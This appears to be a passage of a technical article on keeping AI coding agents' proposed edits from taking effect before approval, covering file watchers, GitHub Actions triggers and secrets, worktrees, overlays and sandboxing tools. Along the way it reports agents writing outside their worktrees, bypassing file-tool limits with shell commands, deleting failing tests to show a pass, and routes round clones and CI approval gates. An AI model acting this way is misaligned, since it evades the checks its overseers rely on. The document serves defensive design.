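You then record everything that changes. Useful signs are new processes, changed process IDs (which mean a restart), log entries, new files in build folders, network connections and differences in the database's structure. Before the edit, you watch the machine for a few minutes so that you don't mistake a scheduled job for a reaction. Once the edit has had time to take effect, you click Undo and record what happens again.

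This needs repeating for each type of file the agent might change, including tests, page templates, migrations, build scripts and settings. New folders, renamed files and changes to two files several seconds apart are also worth testing, since watchers may handle them differently.

The resulting table might look like this for an imaginary project with a Vite website, a Spring Boot server that uses Flyway, and a component written in Rust. The entries follow from the tools' documentation, but a real table should contain what the team observed.

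| File changed | What starts | What remains after Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stylesheet | Vite updates the open page | Nothing |
| JavaScript module | The open page runs the new code | Timers and stored values, until a refresh, and anything the code sent |
| Page template on the server | The browser refreshes | Usually nothing |
| Java source | The editor compiles it and the application restarts | Whatever the start-up code did |
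| Migration | The application restarts and Flyway runs the script | The changed database |
| Rust build script | rust-analyzer runs it | Whatever the script did |

A column for the measured delay is also useful. The table goes out of date when someone installs an editor extension or upgrades a tool, so the team should recheck at least the riskiest rows each time.

### A 20-second review

Suppose a server sends payment reminders each time it starts. The agent edits the script that chooses the recipients and gets the date condition wrong, so the script selects every customer. In the timeline below, the 20-millisecond wait is webpack's default, and the other figures are invented but realistic for a small application.

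| Time in milliseconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The harness writes the file and the kernel queues an event |
| 2 | The watcher reads the event and begins its 20-millisecond wait |
| 22 | The rebuild starts |
| 100 | The diff appears on the user's screen |
| 500 | The rebuild finishes and the server restarts |
| 900 | The new start-up code selects every customer |
| 1,000 | The first reminder leaves |
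| 20,100 | After reading for 20 seconds, the user clicks Undo |
| 20,122 | A second rebuild starts |
| 21,000 | The original start-up code runs |

The user reviewed the change promptly and made the right decision, but the first reminder had gone out 19 seconds earlier. Slower tools wouldn't have helped much. Even if the rebuild and the restart had each taken ten times as long, the first reminder would still have gone out about 11 seconds before the click.

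A longer wait in the watcher could delay the reload past 20 seconds, but the reminders would still be sent if the user took longer than the wait to finish reading, for example because of a phone call.

### Comparing the remedies

Turning off auto-save is the easiest remedy but also the weakest. It prevents accidental saves while an edit is still in the buffer, and VS Code lets developers do it for individual programming languages. It doesn't help when the agent's tool writes directly to the disk or the editor saves the agent's edits itself. It can also conflict with other advice, such as the suggestion from Cursor's support in *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry* to turn auto-save on, with a short delay, so that the agent's edits appear in the editor's file history.

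Grouping writes makes the server less likely to load a mix of old and new files. A team can lengthen the watcher's wait, or the harness can collect all the edits in memory and write them together at the end. The files still reach the disk one after another, but milliseconds apart instead of seconds, which the watcher's wait will normally cover. However, collecting the edits in memory means the agent can't compile its work along the way. The server will also still load a complete change that the user hasn't approved, unless the harness waits for the user's decision before it writes anything.

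Pausing the file watchers comes closer to keeping a proposal free of effects. Watchman, a file-watching service that other tools can subscribe to, already holds back notifications while Git is updating files. According to Watchman's *subscribe*, other programs can also announce the start and end of their own work. A harness could announce the start before the agent's first edit and the end after the user's decision. Each tool's subscription specifies whether it receives the held notifications late or not at all. If they arrive late, a rejected proposal may still cause one unnecessary reload of the original code. A tool that never receives them will also miss approved changes, unless the harness announces those another way.

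This arrangement also fails if the harness crashes during a review. Its connection closes, Watchman treats the work as finished, and tools set for late delivery are notified about files that nobody has approved.

Spring Boot offers a simpler version, a "trigger file" setting that makes DevTools restart the application only after someone updates that file. A harness could update it as soon as the user approves. The agent must not be able to write to the trigger file, and the user has to remember that pressing the editor's reload button may load all pending edits, including unapproved ones.

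Pausing notifications doesn't hide the changed files, however. DevTools turns off page template caching by default, so the server may read a changed template from disk at the next page request, even if no watcher has reported the change. A developer who restarts the server by hand will also load the changed files.

If every trigger in the table is harmless, it is reasonable to let the agent edit the live files and group the edits to avoid broken intermediate builds. If any trigger has a lasting effect, the agent should work in a private copy of the project that the running server doesn't read. The copy needs its own short inventory of triggers, because opening it in an editor can start a second language server, and rust-analyzer will run the copy's build scripts with the same permissions it has in the original.

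## Pushes, pull requests and automatic builds

An agent that works in a private copy still has to show someone its result. Teams usually upload the change to a service such as GitHub, which stores the project's shared repository (its files and their history). The upload can start programs on machines the developer never sees.

### A proposal that is also an event

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of combining everyone's work often and testing each change automatically, so developers learn within minutes if their changes don't fit together. When something happens in the repository, a CI service starts a machine, downloads the code, runs a list of commands and reports whether they succeeded.

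GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. A workflow, a file in the project's `.github/workflows` folder, sets out the commands as one or more jobs. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub gives the job a token, which is a temporary password for the repository. It can also give the job access to secrets, which are passwords and keys the team stored for tasks such as publishing the site.

Developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and push (upload) their Git commits to it. They then open a pull request to propose merging that branch into another, usually the default branch, which holds the team's accepted code. The pull request page shows the diff, and the default branch stays the same until someone merges the changes.

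A pull request is a proposal, but pushing its branch and opening it can both start workflows. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a workflow that responds to pull requests runs by default when someone opens or reopens one, or pushes more commits to it. Workflows can also respond to comments, labels and reviews. Rejecting a pull request can start workflows too, because closing it and deleting its branch are both events. One action may cause several runs. In an example from GitHub, opening an issue (a bug report or request) with two labels starts three runs.

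### Whose code runs, and with what access

When a commit is pushed, GitHub reads the workflow file from the pushed version, even if nobody has merged it. A team may have limited a workflow to the default branch, but an agent that can edit the file can remove that limit or add its own job. The proposal can therefore supply the trigger as well as the code, whereas an edit on the developer's machine mostly sets off tools that someone installed earlier.

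For a pull request, GitHub first makes a trial merge of the proposal and the target branch, then takes both the workflow file and the code from the merged result. A run's credentials depend on where the proposal comes from. People without write access work in a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. GitHub gives runs for their pull requests a read-only token and no other secrets. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* calls these runs generally safe for untrusted code.

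A pull request from a branch in the same repository gets no such protection. GitHub Security Lab reasons that anyone who can create such a branch already has write access, so sharing the secrets with them is safe. That is sensible for a trusted colleague but suits agents badly. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/` and has no access to the repository's Actions secrets while it works. But those branches are in the same repository, so a workflow could run Copilot's code with access to the secrets that GitHub withholds from Copilot itself.

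Another event, `pull_request_target`, is meant for jobs such as labelling pull requests from forks. It gives the workflow secrets and a read-write token, but takes the workflow file and code from the default branch. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how teams undo this protection. To test a fork's code with secrets available, they have the workflow download the proposal and run `make test`. That command follows instructions in the Makefile, which the proposal can change. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

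| Event | Source of workflow file and code | Secrets available? | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | The pushed version | Yes | Depends on settings |
| Pull request, same repository | The trial merge | Yes | Depends on settings |
| Pull request from a fork | The trial merge | No | Read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch | Yes | Read-write, unless limited |
| Comment on a pull request | The default branch | Yes | Depends on settings |

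The settings vary with a repository's age because GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new organizations but did not change existing ones. A workflow file can also request broader permissions than the default, and in the first two rows that file comes from the proposal.

GitHub has made pwn requests harder. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard download step to refuse a fork's code in the most common dangerous cases. It also scheduled a default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories for December 2, 2026. These measures protect against strangers who submit code from forks, but the new download step does not change how same-repository pull requests are handled.

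A workflow's network access doesn't depend on the event that triggers it. GitHub (2026) wrote in March that its hosted runners "currently allow unrestricted outbound network access". It was planning a firewall outside the runner that even an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't change, and aimed to offer a preview in six to nine months. Copilot already works behind a firewall by default, according to GitHub's instructions for customizing that firewall. So unless a team has restricted its runners, code that couldn't contact an unknown server while Copilot was writing it may be able to do so when CI tests it.

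### Tests, previews, messages and other agents

Tests run the proposal's code. Security Lab points out that a proposal can change the build script, add a malicious test or add a package that runs its own script during installation, before any test begins. Even a careless test can delete real records if the job has a working database password.

A preview deployment is a temporary copy of a website, built from a pull request so that reviewers can try it. The proposal's code may run on the runner, on the hosting company's servers and in the reviewers' browsers, and the deployment job needs a key to the hosting account. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* describes a flaw in the company's own preview workflow. The company had long required a maintainer's approval before pull requests could start workflows, but it warns that this protection does not extend to `pull_request_target` workflows that run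 a proposal's code. Cloud Posse found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Some hosting companies connect to the repository directly and build each pull request on their own machines. These builds aren't GitHub Actions workflows, so GitHub's rules for approving workflows don't cover them. The team has to look for a similar setting at the hosting company.

The team's own code usually sends notifications, using a key for the chat or mail service, but some of the text comes from the proposal. If a workflow pastes a pull request's title into a shell command, someone can write a title that the shell runs as a command.

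Other agents may also respond. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that since October 28, 2026, every repository on github.com can use a tool that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. These agents can examine failed builds, write tests and update documentation. They start with read-only access, and separate jobs make any changes. However, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that this protection doesn't cover custom jobs or workflows that grant write permission directly.

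GitHub says that Copilot's Agent Merge feature watches a pull request and fixes whatever blocks it, such as a failing workflow. One agent's proposal can therefore lead a second agent to push more changes, which are new events. Copilot's code review can also approve pull requests, though this is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If a team starts privileged jobs after an approving review, those jobs should check that the reviewer was a person.

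### GitHub's rule for Copilot

Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub and submits its work as a pull request. GitHub (2025) announced in April that Copilot's activity would no longer start workflows automatically. Now no job in a run begins until someone with write access presses "Approve and run workflows". If nobody does so within 30 days, GitHub deletes the run. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes the same procedure for outside contributors.

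On March 13, 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that lets Actions workflows run on Copilot coding agent's work without waiting for approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the wait protects the tokens, secrets and permissions that workflows may hold, but delays the test results that show whether Copilot's work is any good. GitHub's settings page warns that without the wait, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

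By default, workflows still do not run automatically when Copilot pushes to a pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* as of September 20, 2026. The page advises reviewers to look especially closely at changes to workflow files.

Switching the wait off is reasonable for a repository that has no valuable secrets and whose code is already public. Secrets matter even if no current workflow uses them, because a proposed workflow could. I would be wary of switching it off for other repositories, since the button may be the only thing stopping the agent's code from accessing the team's keys.

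The rule also doesn't cover every agent. In June 2026 GitHub applied it to pull requests that workflows create with their own token. But an agent on a developer's machine often pushes with the developer's credentials, and GitHub then treats the push as the developer's own. According to GitHub (2026), anyone with write access can start workflows by default, but new rules can restrict this. A team can give the agent a separate account and use these rules to let it contribute code without starting workflows.

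### Testing before approval

Reviewers have good reason to want test results before they approve a change. Until June 2026, pull requests from GitHub's workflow bot could not run CI, so people could accidentally merge them untested, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). But running the tests executes the proposed code before the reviewer has decided whether to approve it.

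GitHub's button deals with this circularity by having the reviewer decide first whether the code is safe to run, and later whether to merge it. This works, but the reviewer has to inspect the code before knowing whether it compiles, and again after each push, which makes them more likely to approve by reflex.

A two-stage build removes most of the need for the early decision. The first run can start at once because it has no secrets, no permission to deploy and no outbound access. Jobs that need credentials wait for a second run, which starts only after approval.

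Security Lab published the basis of this design. An ordinary pull request workflow builds the untrusted code without privileges and saves the results in a file called an artifact. When it finishes, a second workflow starts with secrets and write access, reads the artifact and, for example, posts the test results as a comment. The second workflow must treat the artifact as data. If the artifact is a program built from the proposal, running it in the second workflow would give the proposal the privileges that the first withheld.

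In that design, the second workflow starts automatically, so the team has to add an approval step. A maintainer can approve the run with a label such as "safe to test", but Security Lab warns that someone can push new code after the label is added and before the run starts. The ok-to-test project, listed on Ecosyste.ms, has the maintainer approve a Git commit by writing a comment that includes the first seven characters of its identifier. Tying approval to an exact version matters for every kind of commit, not only for builds.

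The simplest way to keep secrets out of the first stage is to have the agent work in a fork under its own account. GitHub then withholds secrets and write permission, whatever the workflow file requests. In a private repository, an administrator has to enable workflows for forks. Blocking network access takes more work. The team can use its own runner behind a firewall that allows only the connections GitHub Actions needs, and destroy the machine after each run so that nothing carries over to the next. The agent's credentials should also lack GitHub's separate permission to change workflow files, because otherwise the agent could move the job to a runner with open network access.

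### What the first run cannot test

Without secrets or a network, the first run can't download packages from a private registry, call a payment company's test service or check that a deployment works. The runner can have the project's usual packages installed in advance, but a proposal that adds a new one will fail until someone makes it available.

Stand-ins cover part of this. A fake payment service can check that the code sends the right amount, but it imitates the real service only as well as whoever wrote it understood it. A small database of invented customers can show that a migration runs, but not how long it would lock a table with 50 million rows or whether an odd record from years ago would stop it.

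A passing result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a proposal can include changes to the tests. An agent that can't fix a bug might delete the test that detects it, and the page would still show a green tick. Reviewers should read changes to tests as carefully as changes to the program. Running the old tests against the new code also helps, although a legitimate change in behavior will make some of them fail.

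GitHub tests a trial merge of the pull request with the default branch, so an earlier pass may no longer hold if the default branch changes later. If the two conflict, GitHub doesn't start pull request workflows until someone resolves the conflict.

### Redesigning one workflow

An imaginary clinic's booking site has a workflow that starts three jobs on every push to any branch. The first runs the unit tests, which check small parts of the program separately. The second publishes a preview site and posts the link in the team's chat. The third applies migrations to a test database that all developers and previews share.

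An agent proposes to rename the `phone` column to `mobile` and updates the pages that use it. It pushes its branch, and within five minutes the tests pass, the preview is online and the migration has renamed the column. Everyone else's code still uses `phone`, so their booking pages stop working. The next morning, the reviewer decides the old name was better, closes the pull request and deletes the branch, but the column is still called `mobile`.

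The team begins by classifying the jobs.

| Job | What it needs | Who or what notices | When it should run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code and its packages | Nobody, if the job has no network or secrets | At once |
| Preview site | A hosting key and a chat key | The hosting company and colleagues | After approval to publish |
| Migration | The database password | The shared database and everyone using it | After the merge |

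The tests did no harm here, but the old design gave them too much access. They ran with an open network, and a changed workflow file could have requested the database password.

In the new design, the agent pushes to its own fork, where workflows don't run by default. Opening the pull request starts the first workflow run, on an isolated runner. The workflow runs the unit tests, builds the preview's files without publishing them, and applies the migration to a disposable database of invented patients. It also tests the old booking pages against the renamed column, and they fail. The reviewer learns this from a report, so no colleague has to discover it.

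If the reviewer wants to try the site, they approve the preview for that exact version. A workflow from the default branch then uploads the finished files without running them. Its key can only publish previews, and the preview uses a temporary database. A nightly job deletes the previews of closed pull requests. The migration reaches the shared database only after someone merges the change.

Suppose that the reviewer rejects the proposal after the first run, without asking for a preview:

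| Possible trace | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test database | The column has a new name | No change |
| Hosting company | A public preview, until someone deletes it | Nothing |
| Team chat | A link to the preview | Nothing |
| Runner | No firewall, so code could have sent data anywhere | Destroyed, with no data sent outside GitHub |
| GitHub | The pull request, its commits, logs and artifacts | The same |

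If the reviewer approves a preview and then rejects the change, the hosting company will already have received the files. The team should decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

CI caches, which store downloaded packages and partial builds to make later runs faster, can also carry effects from one run to another. Before June 2026, a workflow started by an outsider's comment could write to the default branch's cache, and a trusted workflow might later load and run what it had stored there. GitHub stopped this by making that cache read-only for such workflows (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). In the clinic's case, the first run should not write to any cache that later privileged jobs read.

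GitHub's own records remain under either design. Since October 1, 2026, GitHub has kept checks, run records, logs and artifacts for 90 days by default, according to Private DevOps. A closed pull request also stays on the site, with its commits. For most teams these records are a useful history and shouldn't count as effects. But if the agent's code contained a password or a test printed a patient's name, rejecting the proposal won't remove it, and anyone who can read the repository may still find it.

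## Keeping file changes out of the live workspace

An agent may edit, compile and test a change dozens of times on the developer's machine before the change is ready to push. If the agent edits the live files, each attempt can trigger file watchers, restarts and migrations. Its edits therefore need to be kept where the programs that react to file changes won't read them.

Harnesses usually keep proposed file changes in memory, a Git worktree, an overlay filesystem, a copy-on-write clone, or a container or virtual machine. Choosing between them involves a compromise between isolating the changes and being able to run the code. Most code needs packages, settings, ports and often a database to run, but anything the agent shares with the live system could let an unapproved change affect that system.

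### A diff in memory

The simplest place to hold a proposed edit is the harness's own memory. Claude Code's Manual mode does this with most edits, keeping them as diffs until the user approves them. File watchers don't react to the pending edits, but the agent can't compile or test them.

An agent can still get some feedback on an edit that exists only in memory. Editors send the text of unsaved files to language servers, so a language server can detect a misspelled variable before the edit is saved. Checks that need the compiler are harder, because the compiler reads files from disk.

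The source code of *bacon-ls 0.29.0*, a Rust tool, shows one way to check an unsaved edit outside the live workspace. The tool fills a shadow directory with hard links, which are extra names for files already on the disk. It writes the edited text to a temporary file, then renames that file over the link. The compiler reads the edited version in the shadow directory, while the real file keeps its old text. Writing directly to the link would have changed the real file, because both names refer to the same data. A build script that wrote to one of the other links would change a real file in this way, so the method suits checking code better than running it.

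### Cursor's shadow workspace

Cursor's developers faced the same problem in 2024. Plushcap's *Iterating with Shadow Workspaces*, a summary of Cursor's blog post, describes a hidden editor window in which an AI could edit code without disturbing the user. The AI received lints (automatic warnings about likely mistakes) in that window and could revise its work before showing it to anyone.

How to run the code remained unsolved, because the AI's version needed a place on disk separate from the user's files. Plushcap's *September 2024 Summaries* (2024) mentions a possible solution for Linux, a folder proxy built with FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem. Such a proxy can show the edited files to the AI's programs and the originals to all other programs. It was harder to build for macOS and Windows, and it would not have stopped the AI's programs from using the network.

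In October 2024, the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast asked Cursor's founders how code running in the background could avoid modifying the database (*Transcript for Cursor Team*). One founder, Sualeh, suggested database branches, which are separate versions of a database that an agent could test against. His colleague Aman said it would be interesting to branch a file system as well.

Cursor has since removed the shadow workspace. In the forum thread *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?*, Cursor's support staff said that the agent now checks for lint errors after it makes edits, and that isolated background work has moved to Git worktrees and cloud agents. One user had asked the agent to turn the feature back on and believed it had done so, but support replied that the setting no longer has any effect.

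After the change, the agent in Cursor's default mode still gets lints, but only once its edit is in the live files. Users who want isolation have to choose it.

### Git worktrees

A Git worktree is an extra folder attached to an existing repository. It has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history and remote (the copy on a service such as GitHub), according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*. Cursor recommends worktrees for running several agents on one project without conflicts. In the usual routine, which Cursor's support staff described in *Working with Worktrees in Cursor*, the agent works in the worktree, and the user reviews the result before applying or discarding it. Cursor automatically deletes old worktrees once there are about 20.

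A worktree inside the project folder might trigger the same file watchers as a live edit. Cursor keeps its worktrees in `~/.cursor/worktrees`, according to the thread *How do you get worktree edits to "apply"?*, so a server that watches the project folder won't detect changes to them.

Code can run in a worktree after some preparation. Git fills the new folder from a commit, so it usually lacks installed packages, files containing passwords and the user's uncommitted edits. The worktree manager workmux describes new worktrees as "broken" for this reason. It can copy settings files, link to the packages in the original folder and run installation commands.

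These conveniences can undo some of the isolation. Copying a `.env` file can put working passwords in the worktree. If the package folder is a link, any package the agent upgrades in the worktree also changes in the live project.

A repository's worktrees normally share its Git hooks, the scripts Git runs at events such as a commit. A commit in the private folder can therefore run the same scripts as one in the live folder, and an agent that edits a hook changes what happens at the user's next commit.

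A worktree also doesn't stop the agent from writing elsewhere, because it is an ordinary folder and the agent usually has all the user's permissions. In January 2026, a thread on Cursor's forum reported that parallel agents were writing to the main repository instead of their worktrees.

Even a well-behaved agent's changes can reach the live server during review. Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window* says that users who are ready to test a branch can move it into their "local foreground" with one click. If a server is watching the foreground files, it will then load unapproved code. A team should treat that click as a commit, or test in the worktree instead.

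### Overlay filesystems

An overlay filesystem combines two folders into one view. The lower folder holds the real files, which the agent can't change through the overlay. The upper folder starts empty and collects the agent's changes. When the agent opens a file, the system looks in the upper folder first, then in the lower one if the file isn't there. Linux's built-in version is OverlayFS.

Suppose an agent working in such a view edits `prices.js`, deletes `old-rates.csv` and renames a 2-gigabyte video from `demo.mp4` to `intro.mp4`.

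OverlayFS handles the write by copying `prices.js` into the upper folder and changing the copy. The agent reads the new prices, but a server that uses the real folder still reads the old ones.

When the agent deletes the file, OverlayFS can't remove the real one, so it places a marker called a whiteout at the same path in the upper folder. Lookups reach the whiteout first, so the agent's programs behave as if the file didn't exist.

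The rename takes the most work because the computer copies all 2 gigabytes of the video, even though the video itself hasn't changed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that OverlayFS copies the file into the upper folder, moves the copy to its new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. An optional setting avoids the copying for folders, but not for single files.

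| Path | Real folder | Upper folder | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.js` | Old version | New version | New version |
| `old-rates.csv` | The file | Whiteout | Nothing |
| `demo.mp4` | The video | Whiteout | Nothing |
| `intro.mp4` | Nothing | Full copy of the video | The video |

The user can reject all three changes by deleting the upper folder. If the user approves them, a program copies the new files into the real folder and deletes whatever the whiteouts mark. File watchers on the real folder detect no changes until the program does this.

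If the user edits a file in the meantime that the agent hasn't touched, the agent may see the new version, because it reads untouched files from the real folder. But it won't see any later change the user makes to the original `prices.js`, because it reads its own copy of that file.

### Reviewing what a command did to the disk

Many commands give little indication of what they will change. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, OSDI systems conference, 2026) describes a Linux tool for this problem. When the user types `try` before a command, the tool sets up overlays for the machine's top-level folders, such as `/home` and `/etc`, and runs the real command inside them. It then lists the files that changed and prompts the user to choose whether to apply the changes.

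In their example, a language model writes a script to clean up the folder that contains the script. When run from some locations, the script fails to find that folder and deletes everything the user has permission to write to. With `try`, the user sees that `/home` and `/etc` would be deleted and can reject the changes.

The user can also apply only some of the changes. This can leave an inconsistent result, such as a new file without the folder it belongs in, and `try` warns when that happens. The user can instead save the changes under a name and run the next command on top of them. An agent could install a package, build the project and run the tests this way, with each command using the previous one's results, before anyone approves the changes.

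Because `try` actually runs the command, it can be more accurate than a built-in dry run. With one option set, the dry run of the file-copying program rsync left out changes that `try` reported. `try` was slower, averaging 0.26 seconds across five programs with built-in dry runs, compared with 0.03 seconds for the dry runs.

Running five ChatGPT-written scripts under `try` took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as running them directly. Short commands slowed down more, taking up to about 8 times as long, because setting up the overlays takes a fraction of a second whatever the command does. `try` was still faster than a fully isolated Docker container in all 25 benchmarks, by a factor of 1.1 to 226. The largest speedup was for a file search that changed nothing.

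The main gap in `try` is network access, which stays open unless the user adds the `-x` option. Students ran whole agent sessions inside `try`, and some of those sessions used web pages, email and messaging services. The students could review the resulting changes to their files, but they could not undo anything the agent had sent.

Lamprou and colleagues also designed `try` for accidents, not for programs that try to escape it, so a team that expects hostile code needs a stronger barrier. `try` can still hide chosen files from a command, which stopped a planted script from copying the machine's list of user accounts into a project. Programs inside `try` also ignore some write permissions, so a test might succeed there and fail on the real system.

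### What goes wrong with agents and files

A worktree protects only the project, while `try` covers most of the machine. Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence on how much that matters. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files across 13 harnesses, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

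In the first two groups, 42% of reports involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets. A private copy of the project would not have prevented this harm unless something also stopped the agent from reaching the rest of the disk.

In 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, nobody could fully recover the data or secrets involved. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction.

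Rules about tools often failed because agents had another way to do the same thing. In 77 of the 290 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover its shell commands. An agent that couldn't read a file with the harness's reading tool could still print it with `cat`.

People post about failures and rarely about uneventful sessions, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm, but they are more useful for deciding what to protect. On this evidence, a team should stage changes everywhere the agent can write, or make any part of the disk it doesn't stage read-only.

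### Undoing one command at a time

An overlay's upper folder holds the combined result of everything the agent has done. After 200 commands, it is hard to tell which one deleted a file or to undo only that command. Adding a new layer for each command would help, but lookups slow down as the number of layers grows. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots.

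They built YoloFS, a filesystem that puts the contents of changed files in one flat store and uses a table in memory to record which contents belong to each path. To rename the video in the earlier example, YoloFS only has to change the table, without copying the file. It also records each change in a journal and marks the end of every command, so the agent can return to any earlier point. This doesn't slow ordinary file access. Only the user can commit the changes to the real disk.

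Reading can't be undone, so if a command tries to read a private key in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. The answer applies to every program, so an agent can't get around a refusal by using `cat`.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use this information. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. In the other, it inspected the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command. It was not told to look for trouble, but it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks.

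The other three show that a reviewer can see a destructive change and still accept it. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings as expected. YoloFS kept all of these changes off the real disk, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to spot than in a project with thousands of files.

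A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or reading a file.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code prompted the user without making it less successful, though Codex did as well with its own sandbox. The count covers only prompts that stop the agent while it works, not the review at the end, where YoloFS moves much of the user's effort.

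YoloFS has little effect on speed. It read and wrote large files at speeds within 2% of the ordinary Linux filesystem's. In a test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes, YoloFS added 3.5 seconds, which it spent committing more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS in the same test. Installation is the practical obstacle, because YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel and supports only versions 6.8 and 7.0. It also stages only files.

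### Cloning the project

A copy-on-write clone looks like a second copy of the project, but at first it takes up almost no extra space because both copies share the same data on disk. The filesystem stores new data only when one of them changes. Apple's APFS supports this, as do btrfs and XFS on Linux. Ext4, a common Linux filesystem, doesn't, so a clone there is a full copy.

A clone, unlike a worktree, can include untracked files and the user's uncommitted edits. An overlay shows edits the user makes after the agent starts, but a clone doesn't, so whoever applies the agent's changes has to merge them with those edits.

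*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) adds a review step to such clones. Each agent gets its own clone, where it can edit, compile and test without asking. The operating system prevents the agent's commands from writing to the live project. When the agent asks to commit its changes, Aegis OS merges them with the live files and requests approval.

Zhao timed several ways of copying a project with 1,000 files and 78 megabytes of data. The times are in milliseconds.

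| Method | macOS, APFS | Linux, btrfs | Linux, ext4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS clone | 6.3 | 15.6 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary copy command | 205 | 9.9 | 30.6 |
| Copy command told to clone | 99 | 9.7 | Not supported |
| New Git worktree | 125 | 57 | 64 |

The large advantage is specific to macOS, which can clone a whole folder in one call. On Linux, the ordinary copy command was slightly faster than Aegis OS, partly because it already clones files by default on btrfs. Every method took well under half a second, so speed is a weak reason to choose one over another for a project of this size.

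When Aegis OS clones the workspace, it skips `.git`, compiled output and `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep their packages. The clone of a JavaScript project would therefore lack its packages, and the agent would have to install them again or use a shared copy.

Zhao also counted approval prompts. In 50 scripted sessions with 1,500 tool calls, asking about every change produced 860 prompts, while asking only at commit produced 50, or 94% fewer. Zhao then applied different approval rules to the logs of 52 real coding sessions from a single organization, which contained 28,087 tool calls. Requiring approval for every change produced 14,974 prompts, while requiring it only at commit produced 1,397, or 91% fewer.

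Aegis OS can reduce the number further with a lease, which approves most of an agent's commits for a set time. A person still has to approve changes to Git hooks, CI workflows and build scripts. With a one-hour lease, the scripted sessions needed a single prompt, and in the real logs leases brought the total down to 315. These figures aren't comparable with the others, because under a lease most changes reach the live files without anyone reading them. A development server that watches the live folder will reload a changed source file even if nobody has reviewed it, so a team that wants to approve changes before they take effect should leave leases off.

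The guarantee also depends on an assumption, which Zhao states, that all file changes and shell commands go through Aegis OS. Aegis OS adds its own tools to an existing harness such as Claude Code, which already has tools for editing files and running commands. If those remain available, the agent can use them to bypass the clone and change the live project, so the user has to disable them or install a hook that intercepts them. Zhao describes such a hook in detail for Antigravity, where it blocks most native edits and directs the agent to the Aegis OS tool to use instead. With any harness, it is worth checking that the agent fails when asked to edit a file with its built-in tool.

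### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but they still share the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, so a program that takes control of that system still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

Neither helps with a proposed edit if the live project folder is connected to it, as in Docker's default setup for agents. The agent should get a copy of the project and return a diff. Code can then run much as it would on the real machine, with its own database and ports, without triggering the live file watchers.

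The main drawback of using a new environment is the preparation. Someone has to install the project's tools there and keep them up to date, and a virtual machine needs its own memory. Copying a large project in and the results out also takes time, which partly explains why Docker performed worse than `try`.

Developers can combine these methods. The blog post *agentic coding setup* describes a disposable Linux virtual machine in which several agents work in parallel, each with its own Git worktree and development server. The worktrees keep the agents' file changes separate, and the virtual machine isolates the agents from the author's desktop. The virtual machine can still push to GitHub, where a push can start workflows.

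### Documents and spreadsheets

Private copies work for any kind of file, but a reviewer also has to see what changed. An ordinary line-by-line diff can't display changes to a spreadsheet because the file is stored in a compressed format. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace that keeps a journal of staged changes alongside the accepted files. The workspace shows spreadsheet changes by row and cell and presentation changes by slide, and it can apply the staged changes or roll them back.

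StagedWorkspace also deals with outdated search results, a problem that programmers rarely meet. Agents often search text extracted from each document but edit the original. If an agent changes cell B12 in a budget and then searches for the total, the extracted text may still contain the old figure. StagedWorkspace compares a fingerprint of the current file with the one recorded when it extracted the text, and labels the result "stale" if they differ.

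Hua and colleagues found that agents scored higher on 57 editing tasks when they could inspect the diff before submitting. The researchers did not measure whether the diffs helped human reviewers, but a person deciding whether to approve a new budget needs to see the changed cells.

### What still gets out of a private copy

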